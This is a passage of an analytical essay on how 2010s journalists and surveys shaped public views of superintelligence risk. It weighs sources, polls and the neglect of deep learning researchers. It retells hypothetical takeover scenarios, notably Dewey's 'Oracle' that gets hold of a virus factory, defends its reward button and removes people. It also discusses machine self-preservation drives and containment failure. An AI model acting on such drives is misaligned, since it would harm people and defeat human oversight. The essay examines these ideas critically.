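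To show that he was not alone, Goertzel named Hanson, Bostrom and Kurzweil as people who knew the institute's view well and did not accept the Scary Idea. Bostrom may not have belonged on this list, since five years later Goertzel described Bostrom's book as the most rigorous presentation of the Scary Idea so far. Either Bostrom had become more worried or Goertzel had misjudged him in 2010.

### What Goertzel still disputed in 2015

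By then Goertzel was close to Bostrom and Yudkowsky on most points. He agreed that superintelligence was very likely possible, that self-improving machines were a likely route to it, and that such machines would be hard to predict. He expected human-level AGI within one or two decades, and superintelligence within years of that. But he mostly rejected the claim that superintelligence would quite likely end the human race.

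Goertzel mainly objected that Bostrom kept moving from "possible" to "likely" without much justification. For example, Bostrom wrote that a "broad spectrum" of intelligent agents would pursue aims such as self-preservation. Goertzel asked whether that meant 90% of them or 0.01%, and said nobody knew enough to choose.

Goertzel also disputed Omohundro's account of AI drives. Suppose one machine only builds successors that keep its identity and goals, while a rival builds any successor that is powerful enough. The rival has more designs to choose from, so Goertzel expected it to win a struggle between them. If he is right, the strongest machines may not be the ones that protect their goals. This is a good objection to Omohundro, but it is little reassurance to people, because a machine selected only for power has no particular reason to care about them.

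Goertzel's own estimates were no better founded than Bostrom's. He thought the odds of AGI killing everyone were "not that high" and the odds of it saving people from terrorists with other advanced weapons were "pretty high", but admitted that both estimates were subjective. He did, however, observe that nearly all the core ideas in Bostrom's book had appeared in Yudkowsky's writing earlier or at about the same time, which bears on how many independent voices the public was hearing.

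### How Barrat used his optimists

In *Our Final Invention*, Barrat uses Goertzel both as evidence that people are trying to build AGI and as one of the optimists he sets out to answer. Goertzel was ideal evidence because he said openly what he was doing. But his company, Novamente, was tiny, and by Barrat's later account Goertzel told him that AGI still needed a technical breakthrough. A large company with the same aim would have been more alarming. McCluskey notes that Barrat insisted Google must have an AGI project although Norvig denied it, and that his only evidence was that Google considered something like AGI desirable. A few months after the book came out, Google bought DeepMind, which did aim at general intelligence, so Barrat's suspicion soon looked more plausible than his evidence had made it.

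Barrat gives two chapters to Kurzweil, who predicted human-level AI for 2029 and the Singularity for 2045. Kurzweil expected people to merge with the technology, in which case there would be no separate race of machines to fear. Brooks had called robots allies years before Omohundro published his argument.

The three disagreed with Barrat about different things. Kurzweil accepted Barrat's dates but disputed the outcome, while Goertzel agreed that disaster was possible and questioned how likely it was. Brooks rejected the idea that people and robots would be rivals. Calling all three "optimists" hides these differences, which McCluskey wanted Barrat to explore when he complained that the book showed too little curiosity about why experts disagreed.

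McCluskey had noticed that critics who ignored one of Yudkowsky's arguments had often thought about another step and rejected it, and had concluded that the argument they were ignoring would not change their minds. The risk model that Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy use shows why this can be reasonable. In their model, a catastrophe requires several failures together. Three of these correspond to points on which Bostrom and Goertzel differ:

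- People fail to contain the machine, partly because they can't tell what its values are.
- People fail to give it safe goals.
- The machine does not develop safe goals by itself.

If the other conditions are certain, the probability of catastrophe is the product of these three probabilities. As an invented example, a person who puts each failure at 80% gets about 51%. Someone who agrees about two of them but puts the third at 5% gets about 3%, and doesn't need to answer every argument about the other two.

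The complaint is therefore fair. Barrat did include people who disagreed with him, but to explain their disagreement he had to identify which step of the argument each of them rejected. Goertzel had set out his answer online three years before the book appeared, and the two men had worked together on a poll in 2011. McCluskey mentions a similar gap. Barrat cites one of the people who object to building a machine with an unchangeable utility function, but he does little to analyse the objection.

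### The AGI-11 poll

Barrat and Goertzel polled attendees of AGI-11, the 2011 conference in Goertzel's series, about when AGI would arrive. Justis Mills reports in *AGI-11 survey*, a page on the website of the research project AI Impacts, that they e-mailed two questions after the event. More than 200 people had registered and 60 answered, a response rate under 30%.

The first question was when AGI would arrive, with five possible answers ranging from "before 2030" to "never". Nearly half chose a date before 2030, and nearly 90% a date before 2100. These figures fit the more detailed percentages Tim Urban later published. Because the question described AGI as "however I define it", two people who gave the same date may have had very different machines in mind. Many respondents wrote that they wanted more or different options.

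The second question was whether AGI would be a net positive for humankind, true or false. About 85%, or about 51 of 60 people, answered "true".

Barrat, in his Mountain Beltway interview, and Urban both reported only the dates, so general readers heard much less about the second result, which was that most of the people who gave those dates were looking forward to AGI. Taken alone, the dates support Barrat's case that AGI is coming fairly soon, but the second result complicates that case.

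### The two other surveys

Two years before Barrat's poll, Goertzel, his father Ted and Seth Baum, who later reviewed Barrat's book, questioned 21 people at the AGI-09 conference in Washington. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that eleven were academics, six of them PhD students, and that all but four of the 21 were doing AI research. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, their median estimates gave AI a 10% chance of passing a Turing test by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. To pass, a machine has to converse well enough for people to take it for a human. The respondents disagreed widely about the danger, and four saw more than a 60% chance of a bad outcome for humanity, whether an open-source project, a company or the US military built the machine.

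Goertzel and colleagues concluded that the belief that human-level AGI was "just around the corner" was no longer fringe, and said that earlier polls broadly agreed with theirs. One was a 2006 poll at AI@50, a conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary. A blogger objected in *when will the computers get radically brilliant?* (2010) that 41% of the respondents there had put human-level AI more than 50 years away and another 41% had answered "never". The poll's results support the blogger. Only 23 of the 123 people who answered, under a fifth, expected such machines by 2056, compared with two thirds at AGI-11 who expected AGI by 2050. The AI@50 question was more demanding, since it asked about simulating *every* aspect of human intelligence, but the choice of conference probably explains much of the difference.

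In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Bostrom tried to survey a wider range of people about when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reports the results for four groups. The dates below are medians, and the last column gives the average probability respondents assigned to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, described in the questionnaire as an existential catastrophe.

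| Group | Asked | Answered | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 2011 | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2048 | 2080 | 18% |
| AGI conferences, Oxford, 2012 | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2040 | 2065 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 (10%) | 2050 | 2093 | 6% |
| 100 most cited living AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2050 | 2070 | 8% |
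| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2040 | 2075 | 18% |

The groups differ little about when human-level machines will arrive. The most cited authors who answered gave a 50% chance by a date only ten years later than the people at the AGI conferences did. They differ much more about what follows. The AGI group gave a median 90% chance that superintelligence would arrive within 30 years of human-level machines, while the most cited authors gave 50%. When the group averages are weighted by the number of answers, the chance of an extremely bad outcome is about 22% among the conference-goers and 7% among the Greek researchers and the most cited authors combined.

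The combined figures are therefore misleading as a summary of expert opinion. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the 170 answers came from leading AI researchers, while 72 came from an AGI conference. More than two thirds came from people who had attended events that Müller or Bostrom helped to organise. If the two men had recruited equal numbers from each group, the 18% figure would have been about 14%.

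People who think the subject is confused may also have refused to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, told the organisers that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom wrote again to 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. These gave no sign that the missing people expected later dates, but three answers are far too few to settle the question. The invitation to the most cited authors also said that Bostrom would use the results in a book called *Superintelligence*, which may have put off researchers who disliked the word.

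### What a conference poll can show

A poll like this can show that a group of knowledgeable people holds an opinion. At least 40 people at AGI-11 in 2011 expected AGI by 2050, so the belief was not limited to novelists and Kurzweil. The poll is much weaker evidence of what everyone at the conference thought. If 200 people registered and 140 did not answer, the true share expecting AGI by 2050 could be anywhere from 20% to 90%. More answers from the same conference would narrow that range but still not represent the whole AI field. The problem continued after Barrat's book, when Future Timeline (2018) used the term "industry leaders" for respondents to a 2018 poll that Goertzel's later company, SingularityNET, ran at a conference on human-level AI.

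Survey results can depend as much on the wording of a question as on who is asked. In the AGI-11 poll, 85% answered "true" when asked whether AGI will be a net positive event. A year later, Müller and Bostrom asked people at the next AGI conference to divide 100% among five outcomes. Respondents gave an average of 24% to existential catastrophe and another 12% to outcomes that were bad on balance. Both results can be accurate, because answering "true" to the AGI-11 question doesn't rule out serious danger. Someone who sees a one in four chance of extinction and a good chance of enormous benefits can honestly give that answer.

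## Nick Bostrom and the other writers of 2013 to 2015

Barrat began his reporting with Vassar and Yudkowsky in California. Other journalists of the period could begin at Nick Bostrom's institute in Oxford or, from 2014, with his book. Most of them, like Barrat, heard about the danger mainly from people who already believed in it. Only two, John Markoff and Raffi Khatchadourian, had wide access to working AI researchers.

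### An Oxford source for older arguments

Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September. Reviewing the book in the journal *Futures*, Brundage (2015) described the earlier literature on long-term AI risk as mostly conference papers such as Omohundro's, wide-ranging edited volumes, and journalistic books such as Barrat's. He found Bostrom's book clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than these.

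This mattered to journalists because a reporter who relied on Yudkowsky had to explain why readers should listen to someone who had dropped out before high school, whereas one who relied on Bostrom could simply call him an Oxford philosopher. Bostrom knew that the subject had a bad reputation. *The Doomsday Invention*, Khatchadourian's (2015) profile of him for *The New Yorker*, quotes him as saying that "cranks" had traditionally occupied it and that academics kept away because they did not want to look flaky.

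But the arguments began outside Oxford. Khatchadourian recounts that Bostrom joined the Extropians' e-mail list in 1996, as a graduate student in London. A year later Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, part of a movement that expected technology to transform human beings. He wrote his first paper on superintelligence that decade, mainly for readers in the movement. Khatchadourian does not consider *Superintelligence* deeply original. He thinks Bostrom's contribution was to apply the standards of analytic philosophy to "a messy corpus of ideas" from the margins of academic thought. Goertzel, too, had found nearly all the book's core ideas in Yudkowsky's writing.

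Bostrom also had direct ties to the Singularity Institute, which listed him among its advisers. He and Yudkowsky wrote a chapter, "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", for a Cambridge handbook published the same year as *Superintelligence*. In 2012, he and Carl Shulman, a researcher who worked with the institute, had published a paper on the difficulty of building human-level AI. In the acknowledgments of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thanks Yudkowsky, Shulman and Muehlhauser. He also thanks people from outside the institute, including Stuart Russell, who wrote the standard AI textbook with Norvig, and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Shane Legg.

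A journalist who quoted both Yudkowsky and Bostrom therefore had fewer than two independent sources. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an expert endorses a sound argument 80% of the time and an unsound one 40% of the time. A reader who starts out 50% confident that the argument is sound should become 67% confident after one endorsement and 80% confident after two independent ones. But if the second expert repeats the first one's opinion nine times in ten, the second endorsement raises the reader's confidence only from 67% to about 68%.

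Bostrom spent years working through the arguments for himself, and he warned readers of *Superintelligence* that many of its points were probably wrong. His agreement with Yudkowsky is good evidence that the argument is coherent enough to hold up under a careful philosopher's scrutiny, but weaker evidence about how machines will behave, because he had no experimental results that Yudkowsky lacked.

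### Ross Andersen's week in Oxford

Ross Andersen published "Omens" in *Aeon* in February 2013, eight months before Barrat's book came out. He had spent a week with Bostrom in Oxford the previous December. Andersen quotes six people: Bostrom, Daniel Dewey, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg, Toby Ord and Robin Hanson. The first five worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Hanson, whom Andersen met for lunch in Washington, was a research associate there. The institute reprinted the opening in a notice on its website and said the essay had been very popular.

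Dewey, the institute's specialist in superintelligence, does most of the explaining. He asks Andersen to imagine an "Oracle", a machine that only answers questions. Its makers press a button whenever it solves an engineering problem correctly, and its goal is to get as many presses as possible over the entire future. At first it behaves very well, because this makes people use it more and tell it more about the world. Then someone asks it to cure a rare disease. It supplies a gene sequence for a virus that turns out to be a tiny factory under its control. The machine uses the factory to build defences around its button and to remove first people and then anything else that might threaten future presses.

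This is close to the story of Barrat's Busy Child. In both, a machine with a harmless goal gets nanotechnology by giving people something they want, then kills them because they are in the way. Dewey also describes the failure of a sealed box in much the same terms as Yudkowsky. The two institutes worked so closely together that researchers in Oxford and California are unlikely to have arrived at the same scenario separately, though someone who read "Omens" in February and *Our Final Invention* in October might have thought they had.

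Dewey had studied robotics and computer science at Carnegie Mellon University and worked as a software engineer at Google. While there, he wrote a paper on the motivation of intelligent agents and sent it unsolicited to Bostrom. A year later the institute hired him. Dewey knew a large technology company from the inside, but Andersen met him only because he had left it to work on this problem. Former colleagues who had read the same papers and stayed at Google were not in Oxford to give their views.

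To his credit, Andersen noticed deep learning. He mentions that a team under Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto had made "a huge breakthrough" in 2012, but he asked Dewey about it rather than Hinton. Dewey said the work was important but the really impressive results were hidden in AI journals. His example was a University of Alberta program that learned to play a three-dimensional version of *Pac-Man* without being told the rules. Its makers only punished it when a ghost caught it.

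Dewey's answer holds up better than deep learning's later success might suggest. By the end of 2013, DeepMind had combined deep learning with this kind of trial-and-error learning in a system that played seven Atari games. But Dewey was commenting on someone else's research. Hinton could have told Andersen what deep learning could not yet do and how soon he expected that to change.

The essay was not one-sided, despite its narrow range of sources. When Andersen asked whether AI was the most severe near-term threat to humanity, Dewey called this "a hypothesis we are holding lightly". Ord said he was unsure whether existential risk was a bigger issue than global poverty and was dividing his time between them. In "Omens", people at the centre of the subject sound less certain than Barrat does in his first chapter.

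### Sam Frank and Barrat's first two sources

Sam Frank came to the subject in almost the same way as Barrat. In *Come With Us If You Want to Live* (2015), a report for Harper's, he describes attending a conference on "cybernetic immortality" in New York in June 2013. Vassar, who had left the Singularity Institute the year before to start a medical research company, began talking to him there. Frank found him exhausting but sought him out again the next morning and asked about Yudkowsky. A month later, Frank interviewed Yudkowsky at MIRI in Berkeley.

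Frank then attended a long weekend workshop at the Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation associated with MIRI that teaches people to reason better. He met its president, Julia Galef, and other staff and students. One participant, whom he had already seen at MIRI, gave humanity about a 30% chance of getting through another century without an intelligence explosion. Frank knew Bostrom only through his writings, and he mentions Hanson as an economist who used to share a blog with Yudkowsky.

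Barrat and Frank started with the same two men, in the same order, but wrote very different accounts. Barrat came away convinced he had found the most important question of our time. Frank, a democratic socialist who had been arrested at an Occupy Wall Street march, was more interested in the politics of the people he met and their confidence that a rational elite could save the world. He attributes MIRI's support at least as much to Yudkowsky's rhetorical ability as to his technical skill. He also reports that AI researchers disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion was possible.

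Some of his evidence complicates the usual picture of the circle by showing that readers of Yudkowsky's website, LessWrong, did not all share Yudkowsky's priorities. In a 2013 survey, 1,636 readers chose the catastrophe they thought most likely to kill at least 90% of humanity before 2100. Unfriendly AI came third, behind engineered pandemics and environmental collapse.

Frank met one working machine-learning researcher at the workshop, a Google scientist who studied neural networks and slept in the same room. The scientist, who had come on a whim, called the other participants the nicest people you could meet, then asked whether effective, rational people would really be there. Frank reports his opinion of the participants but not his views on superintelligence, so the conversation doesn't help readers judge Yudkowsky's argument.

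The comparison with Barrat suggests that a writer's first sources do not determine his conclusion, though they did limit what both Barrat and Frank could tell their readers. Barrat explained the argument at length but did not include a strong opponent from the laboratories. Frank distrusted the people making the argument and wrote little about the technical dispute.

### Writers who worked from earlier books

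Tim Urban published two essays about superintelligence on his blog, Wait But Why, in January 2015. The second begins with a quotation from Bostrom. A repost of that essay, *Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI)*, preserves his reading list of articles and three books. He recommends Bostrom's book as the most rigorous account of the dangers and Barrat's as the best overview of the topic.

Urban had clearly read widely, but the books he read did not necessarily draw on independent sources. He reported two surveys of when human-level AI would arrive, Müller and Bostrom's and Barrat and Goertzel's AGI-11 poll. Martin Ford also used Barrat's poll in the chapter on superintelligence in *Rise of the Robots* (2015), a book mainly about jobs. The answers 60 conference-goers gave in 2011 therefore reached at least two large new audiences four years later, both times presented as what experts believed.

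The most detailed response to Urban also came from within the circle. That May, Muehlhauser, the head of MIRI, published a list of corrections titled *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2015). He agreed with the essays in general but wrote that many details needed correcting or clarifying. He thought the essays were probably among the most-read introductions to the subject since Kurzweil's book a decade earlier. Muehlhauser was well qualified to find mistakes in a summary of his own side's case, but he was less likely to object to assumptions he shared with Urban.

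Calum Chace, a novelist and former businessman, published *Surviving AI* in the same year. It is mostly a survey of other people's published arguments. By 2015 a writer could assemble a respectable introduction to superintelligence from Kurzweil, Barrat and Bostrom, with some of the replies to them, without interviewing anyone. Published arguments are easier to check than remarks in a conversation, but a survey of books tends to favour the side that has written them, and few sceptical researchers had written one.

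### Whom the reporters interviewed

The table covers the three writers who relied mainly on interviews.

| Where the sources worked | Andersen, 2013 | Frank, 2015 | Khatchadourian, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute (MIRI) | None | Vassar (by then its former president), Yudkowsky | None |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | Bostrom, Dewey, Armstrong, Sandberg, Ord, Hanson | None; Bostrom from his writings | Bostrom, Sandberg, Ord |
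| AGI community | None | None | None |
| AI laboratories and university departments | None | One unnamed Google scientist | Hinton, Eric Horvitz, David McAllester, Bart Selman, Edward Feigenbaum, Oren Etzioni, Russell, Tomaso Poggio, Tom Mitchell, Jaron Lanier |
| Elsewhere | None on AI | Staff and students at the rationality workshop | The physicist Max Tegmark; Daniel Hill, a friend of Bostrom's |

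The AGI community is missing from all three columns. Barrat worked with Goertzel and, unlike the magazine writers, took the builders of general AI seriously as a group, so his sourcing was broader than theirs in that respect. His dependence on the two institutes was typical, and Andersen's sourcing was narrower still.

Khatchadourian is the exception. Ten of the fifteen named people he interviewed did research in AI or computing, and only three worked at Bostrom's institute. He describes the Singularity Institute in one sentence and refers to Yudkowsky only as its "primary founder". Readers would not have learned Yudkowsky's name from the longest and best-reported article of the period, although many of the ideas in it were partly his.

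### What the laboratories had already said

Markoff had covered Silicon Valley for decades and reported on the subject for *The New York Times* before any of these writers. In July 2009 he described a private meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar in California. According to his article, the scientists generally discounted the idea of a highly centralised superintelligence and were more worried about criminals using AI, about jobs, and about robots that could kill without a human decision. In November 2012 he reported on Hinton's deep learning results.

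Markoff therefore learned about both the alarm and the technology early, from people in the laboratories. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2015), superintelligence is a side issue. His main subject is whether engineers build machines to replace people or to help them, which his sources had spent their careers arguing about. The danger is a smaller part of his account partly because he had wide access and partly because he chose a different subject. A book on that subject doesn't have to refute Bostrom, and sceptical readers would be wrong to treat it as a refutation.

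Khatchadourian went back to three people from the Asilomar meeting. Horvitz, a Microsoft scientist, had organised it as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main professional body. He had been a friend of I. J. Good, who called many of his ideas "partly baked". Horvitz was struck that people outside the field now studied Good's paper on the intelligence explosion like a Bible. He thought researchers should examine the possibility even if they considered it crazy or very unlikely.

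Most of the researchers at the meeting were sceptical. They pointed out that nobody fully understood what intelligence was, whether it had an upper limit, or whether a machine could become more intelligent by redesigning software, without slowly learning from experience. They also thought that a program that fundamentally rewrote itself might break. McAllester, who led the panel on long-term questions, still thought the idea worth taking seriously. He told Khatchadourian that he was uncomfortable saying "we are ninety-nine per cent certain that we are safe for fifty years". Selman, who helped organise the panel, remembered that the researchers were generally politely interested in the idea but did not expect it to happen.

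The panel concluded that researchers needed to do more technical work before anyone could evaluate the dangers. It also hinted that transhumanists had created a "perception of urgency" that might cause unfounded alarm.

Barrat probably did most of his reporting in the three years after the meeting. The people at Asilomar had already thought about superintelligence, and a national newspaper had covered them, but none of them appears in the published extracts from his book. A reporter looking for informed doubters could have found several within a day of reading Markoff's article.

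Khatchadourian had an easier task than Barrat. By 2015 *Superintelligence* had been a bestseller, and AI researchers were used to questions about it. In January of that year Tegmark brought AI researchers together with people who worried about AI at a closed meeting in Puerto Rico. Many prominent researchers then signed an open letter calling for more work on making AI "robust and beneficial". Elon Musk offered $10 million in grants. Bostrom's institute helped evaluate academics' applications and soon received $1.5 million from Musk for a unit of its own. These connections made it easier for a journalist to interview both sides, but the sides were also becoming less independent of each other.

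### What wider access changed

Khatchadourian's account differs most clearly in that it quotes opponents of the idea directly. Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, called the discussion ridiculous because real AI was "eons away". Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said no responsible person expected anything remotely like it within five or ten years, though he accepted that his field would one day have to face the philosophical questions. Lanier, a researcher at Microsoft, refused to treat the matter as a technical debate and compared belief in an AI apocalypse to a religion.

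Khatchadourian also gave readers a better reason for concern than the Busy Child's 3% rewrites. Deep learning had made rapid progress on problems that had held researchers up for years, and the results had changed some researchers' minds. Russell said almost everyone he talked to had seen advances they did not expect. Mitchell, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon, no longer felt the field had "gaping holes" in its knowledge. He thought human-level AI was very far off if intelligence depends on a million separate tricks that evolution found, but that researchers might already have many of the pieces if it depends on about twenty general mechanisms.

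But laboratory researchers were poor at predicting dates, even in their own fields. In October 2014 Poggio, a researcher at MIT, said it would take at least another twenty years of basic research before a machine could describe the content of an image. A month later Google announced a network that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio replied that the system only associated objects with words and did not understand the picture. He may have been right, but the network was already doing at least a simple version of the task he had named.

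Their estimates also varied widely. Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist, gave a 25% chance that human-level AI would arrive by 2030 and a 10% chance that it never would. Hinton did not expect it before 2070. A journalist could have made human-level AI seem close or distant by quoting only one of them.

Most of what Khatchadourian says about the danger still comes from Bostrom, and much of it is the argument about drives and containment that Barrat had already made. Bostrom also worried that learning to control a superintelligence would take longer than building one. Feigenbaum and Etzioni disputed when anyone might build such a machine but did not explain why it would be safe. Russell, a supporter of Bostrom's, told Khatchadourian that as far as he knew nobody had proved the problems were not real.

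This only partly answers the sceptics. The people at Asilomar had questioned whether an intelligence explosion could happen at all, not only when it would happen. Also, someone who predicts a catastrophe usually has to give reasons for expecting it, and Russell's challenge shifts that burden to the sceptics. Still, if Bostrom's account of goals contained an obvious technical mistake, one of ten accomplished researchers might have been expected to point it out, and none does so in the article.

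### Hinton at the Royal Society

Khatchadourian's most valuable source on this point was Hinton, who had spent decades developing neural networks and by 2015 also worked for Google. They met at an AI conference at the Royal Society in London, where Hinton was the keynote speaker. Khatchadourian had travelled there with Bostrom and found him talking with Hinton in a crowd of researchers.

Hinton told Bostrom that he was "in the camp that is hopeless". Bostrom asked whether he meant that AI would not be a cause for good. "I think political systems will use it to terrorize people," Hinton said, adding that he thought agencies such as the NSA were already trying to abuse similar technology. Bostrom then asked why he continued the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

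He therefore worried first about how people would use the machines. A government does not need a superintelligence to use obedient machines against its citizens, and making the machines follow their owner's instructions more reliably would not help the citizens. Barrat's escape story leaves out this danger because the machine's makers lose control of it at the start.

Khatchadourian then asked Hinton whether anyone could control an AI. Hinton compared the question to asking whether a child can control its parents. He said a baby can, because biology has wired its mother to respond, but that there was "not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones.

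Hinton had no position at either institute and worked for a company that was investing heavily in AI. He had less reason than Yudkowsky or Bostrom to exaggerate the danger, so his answer adds more to their case than another quotation from Oxford would have. But it is very weak evidence. Hinton was answering a casual question after a conference, with an analogy from family life, and he did not mention Omohundro's drives or an intelligence explosion. The arguments Bostrom had been presenting that day may have influenced him. Khatchadourian thought Hinton was about to say more when another scientist called everyone away for drinks.

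## The deep learning researchers who were missing

Hinton answered Khatchadourian's question about control in 2015. The published extracts from *Our Final Invention* do not suggest that Barrat had asked Hinton, or anyone else in deep learning, a similar question. They do not mention DeepMind, Hinton or three other researchers closely linked with the method in 2012: Yann LeCun of New York University, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Andrew Ng of Stanford. Any of these names could appear in the rest of the book, and only checking the index would confirm whether they do. But in chapter 7 Barrat explains neural networks and considers who might build general intelligence with them. He would probably have mentioned these researchers there if he had thought them important.

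### The neural networks in the book

In his first chapter, Barrat lists seven organisations working on "cognitive architectures" that their makers hope will reach human-level intelligence. A cognitive architecture is a design for a whole mind, usually with separate parts for jobs such as memory, perception and planning. Two of the seven were Goertzel's and Omohundro's small companies. Another was Cycorp, whose staff had spent decades writing common-sense facts into a computer by hand. Google, also on the list, was about to become a leader in deep learning, but Barrat does not link the two there.

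In chapter 7, Barrat discusses three people who worked with neural networks or similar systems. Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the Palm Pilot, had founded Numenta to build AI based on pattern recognition. Dileep George had left Numenta to run Vicarious. Stephen Grossberg had worked out what each region of the cerebral cortex does, built a neural network to model each one, and was looking for a way to link the models. All three tried to follow the brain's design fairly closely. The deep learning researchers borrowed from the brain more loosely and judged a network mainly by its score on a test.

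LeCun had a low opinion of this selection. In a Reddit Q&A in May 2014, he said that Hawkins had the right intuitions but that Numenta had received more publicity than it deserved, and that he had seen no results to justify the excitement. As a competitor, he was not a neutral judge, but Barrat's readers could still have used his test of asking what each system could do better than others.

Hawkins also disagreed with Barrat's thesis. In January 2014, a reviewer on the blog Quicksilber pointed out that Hawkins expected machines to lack human desires, such as the wish for power and status, and therefore not to turn on their makers. Omohundro could have replied that power can be useful to a machine that doesn't desire it. Barrat could have presented both sides of a good argument, but in chapter 7 he uses Hawkins only as evidence that people are working towards AGI.

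His explanation of how networks learn was also dated. He describes the psychologist Donald Hebb's rule, under which the connection between two artificial neurons grows stronger when they are active together. The networks that succeeded in 2012 learned by backpropagation, which works backwards from the error in the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. Hinton co-authored a landmark paper on this in 1986. Unlike the basic form of Hebb's rule, backpropagation needs a measure of error that a person has to choose, and a discussion of a learning machine's goals would naturally begin with that choice.

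A specialist would probably also have caught Barrat's smaller mistake of placing Frank Rosenblatt, who built the Perceptron, at MIT. Rosenblatt worked at Cornell. Kurzweil, who wrote to him in 1964, says so in *How to Create a Mind* (2012).

### What a reporter could have known by early 2013

The 2012 ImageNet competition, a contest in recognising photographs, changed the field. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million labelled pictures in 1,000 categories. Each program then made five guesses about every new picture, and the judges counted an error if the right label was not among them. Hinton and two of his students at Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a deep neural network that got 15.3% of the pictures wrong. The best rival got 26.2% wrong, slightly worse than the previous year's winner.

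The Toronto network had about 60 million weights. Krizhevsky trained it for five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games.

| Date | Event | Could a reporter have known? |
|---|---|---|
| June 2012 | A Google network learns to detect cats from unlabelled YouTube images | Yes: *The New York Times* reported it |
| October 2012 | The ImageNet organisers announce the Toronto team's win | Yes: Markoff covered Hinton's work on the front page in November |
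| March 2013 | Google buys DNNresearch, the company Hinton had formed with Krizhevsky and Sutskever | Yes, but not the price |
| October 2013 | *Our Final Invention* comes out | – |
| December 2013 | DeepMind publishes its Atari results | Too late for the book |
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind | Too late for the book |

Ng, who helped lead the Google cat project, was easy to find, since about 100,000 people had signed up for his free online machine learning course in autumn 2011. Marcus, who later wrote about Barrat's book for *The New Yorker*'s website, had written there about deep learning in November 2012. He thought the new networks were a real advance but still a long way from human intelligence.

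DeepMind, founded in 2010, was much less visible. Published accounts differ about when it revealed its game-playing system. In *Rule of the Robots* (2021), Martin Ford puts the announcement in January 2013, before Barrat's book. Melanie Mitchell writes in *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019) that DeepMind first presented the work at a machine-learning conference in 2013. DeepMind's paper dates from that December, so Ford is probably wrong, and Barrat could not have read the paper before his book came out.

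### Why Barrat may have missed them

Timing explains much of the absence of deep learning researchers. Barrat seems to have done most of his interviews before the end of 2012, when even many AI researchers doubted deep learning. In a review of *Genius Makers* (2021), the journalist Cade Metz's history of the field, 3M Inside Angle notes that backpropagation "languished without adoption" by the wider AI community until the last decade. Metz describes Hinton phoning Jitendra Malik, a Berkeley professor and leading figure in computer vision, in the spring of 2012. Malik still doubted deep learning then, so Barrat, a filmmaker, could hardly have been expected to see its promise in 2011.

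But the timing doesn't explain why Barrat left the subject out of the finished book. The book uses the name MIRI almost throughout, so he or his editor was still changing the text at the end of January 2013 or later, at least three months after the ImageNet result and two months after Markoff's front-page article. It was probably too late to add a chapter, but he could still have added a paragraph.

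Other writers on the Singularity seem to have missed deep learning too. Edward Betts's website automatically tags books with names and phrases that appear in them. On its page about brain emulation, neither *How to Create a Mind* nor James Miller's *Singularity Rising*, both from 2012, has a tag for Hinton or for Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Chace's *Surviving AI* (2015) have tags for both men. This is weak evidence, because a missing tag doesn't prove that a name is missing from a book, but it fits the idea that people who wrote about superintelligence noticed deep learning only after 2012.

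Vocabulary was another obstacle. Hinton, LeCun, Bengio and Ng, like most AI researchers, did not usually talk about AGI, even though they shared part of Goertzel's ambition. In a 2007 paper, "Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI", Bengio and LeCun asked what kind of learning system could eventually acquire the complicated behaviour people call intelligence.

Barrat attributed the builders' silence to company secrecy, which explains DeepMind's case well. According to Metz, the company sent a video of its Atari player to Luke Nosek, an investor at Peter Thiel's Founders Fund. Nosek and Elon Musk were discussing it on a private plane when Google's chief executive, Larry Page, overheard them and learned that DeepMind existed. If Page found out by accident, Barrat could easily have missed the company. But secrecy cannot explain the absence of university professors who taught public courses.

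The people Barrat trusted also had little enthusiasm for neural networks. In his 2008 post "Failure By Analogy", Yudkowsky criticised researchers who expected a network to think because it resembled the brain in a few respects. He wanted a design whose goals people could understand and prove safe, which a large neural network does not offer. He also seems to have thought there was plenty of time. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), from the month Barrat's book appeared, he talks about a hypothetical AGI project "30 years from now". He adds that people in existing AI projects were far less concerned than he would consider reasonable.

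This last explanation accounts for the most. A late deadline or a secretive company could lead a writer to miss a few deep learning researchers, but a writer who learns the field from people who distrust neural networks has no reason to look for such researchers. This explanation is also the hardest to verify, because only Barrat knows whether he considered calling the researchers in Toronto and decided against it.

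### DeepMind's ties to the circle

The circle had some connection to deep learning, because two of DeepMind's three founders had spent time in the circle. Shane Legg, once a member of the Extropians' e-mail list, had worked for Goertzel's company Webmind around 2000. He later suggested "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel as a book title. Legg wrote his doctoral thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", at IDSIA in Switzerland, and the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch gave him a $10,000 prize for his work.

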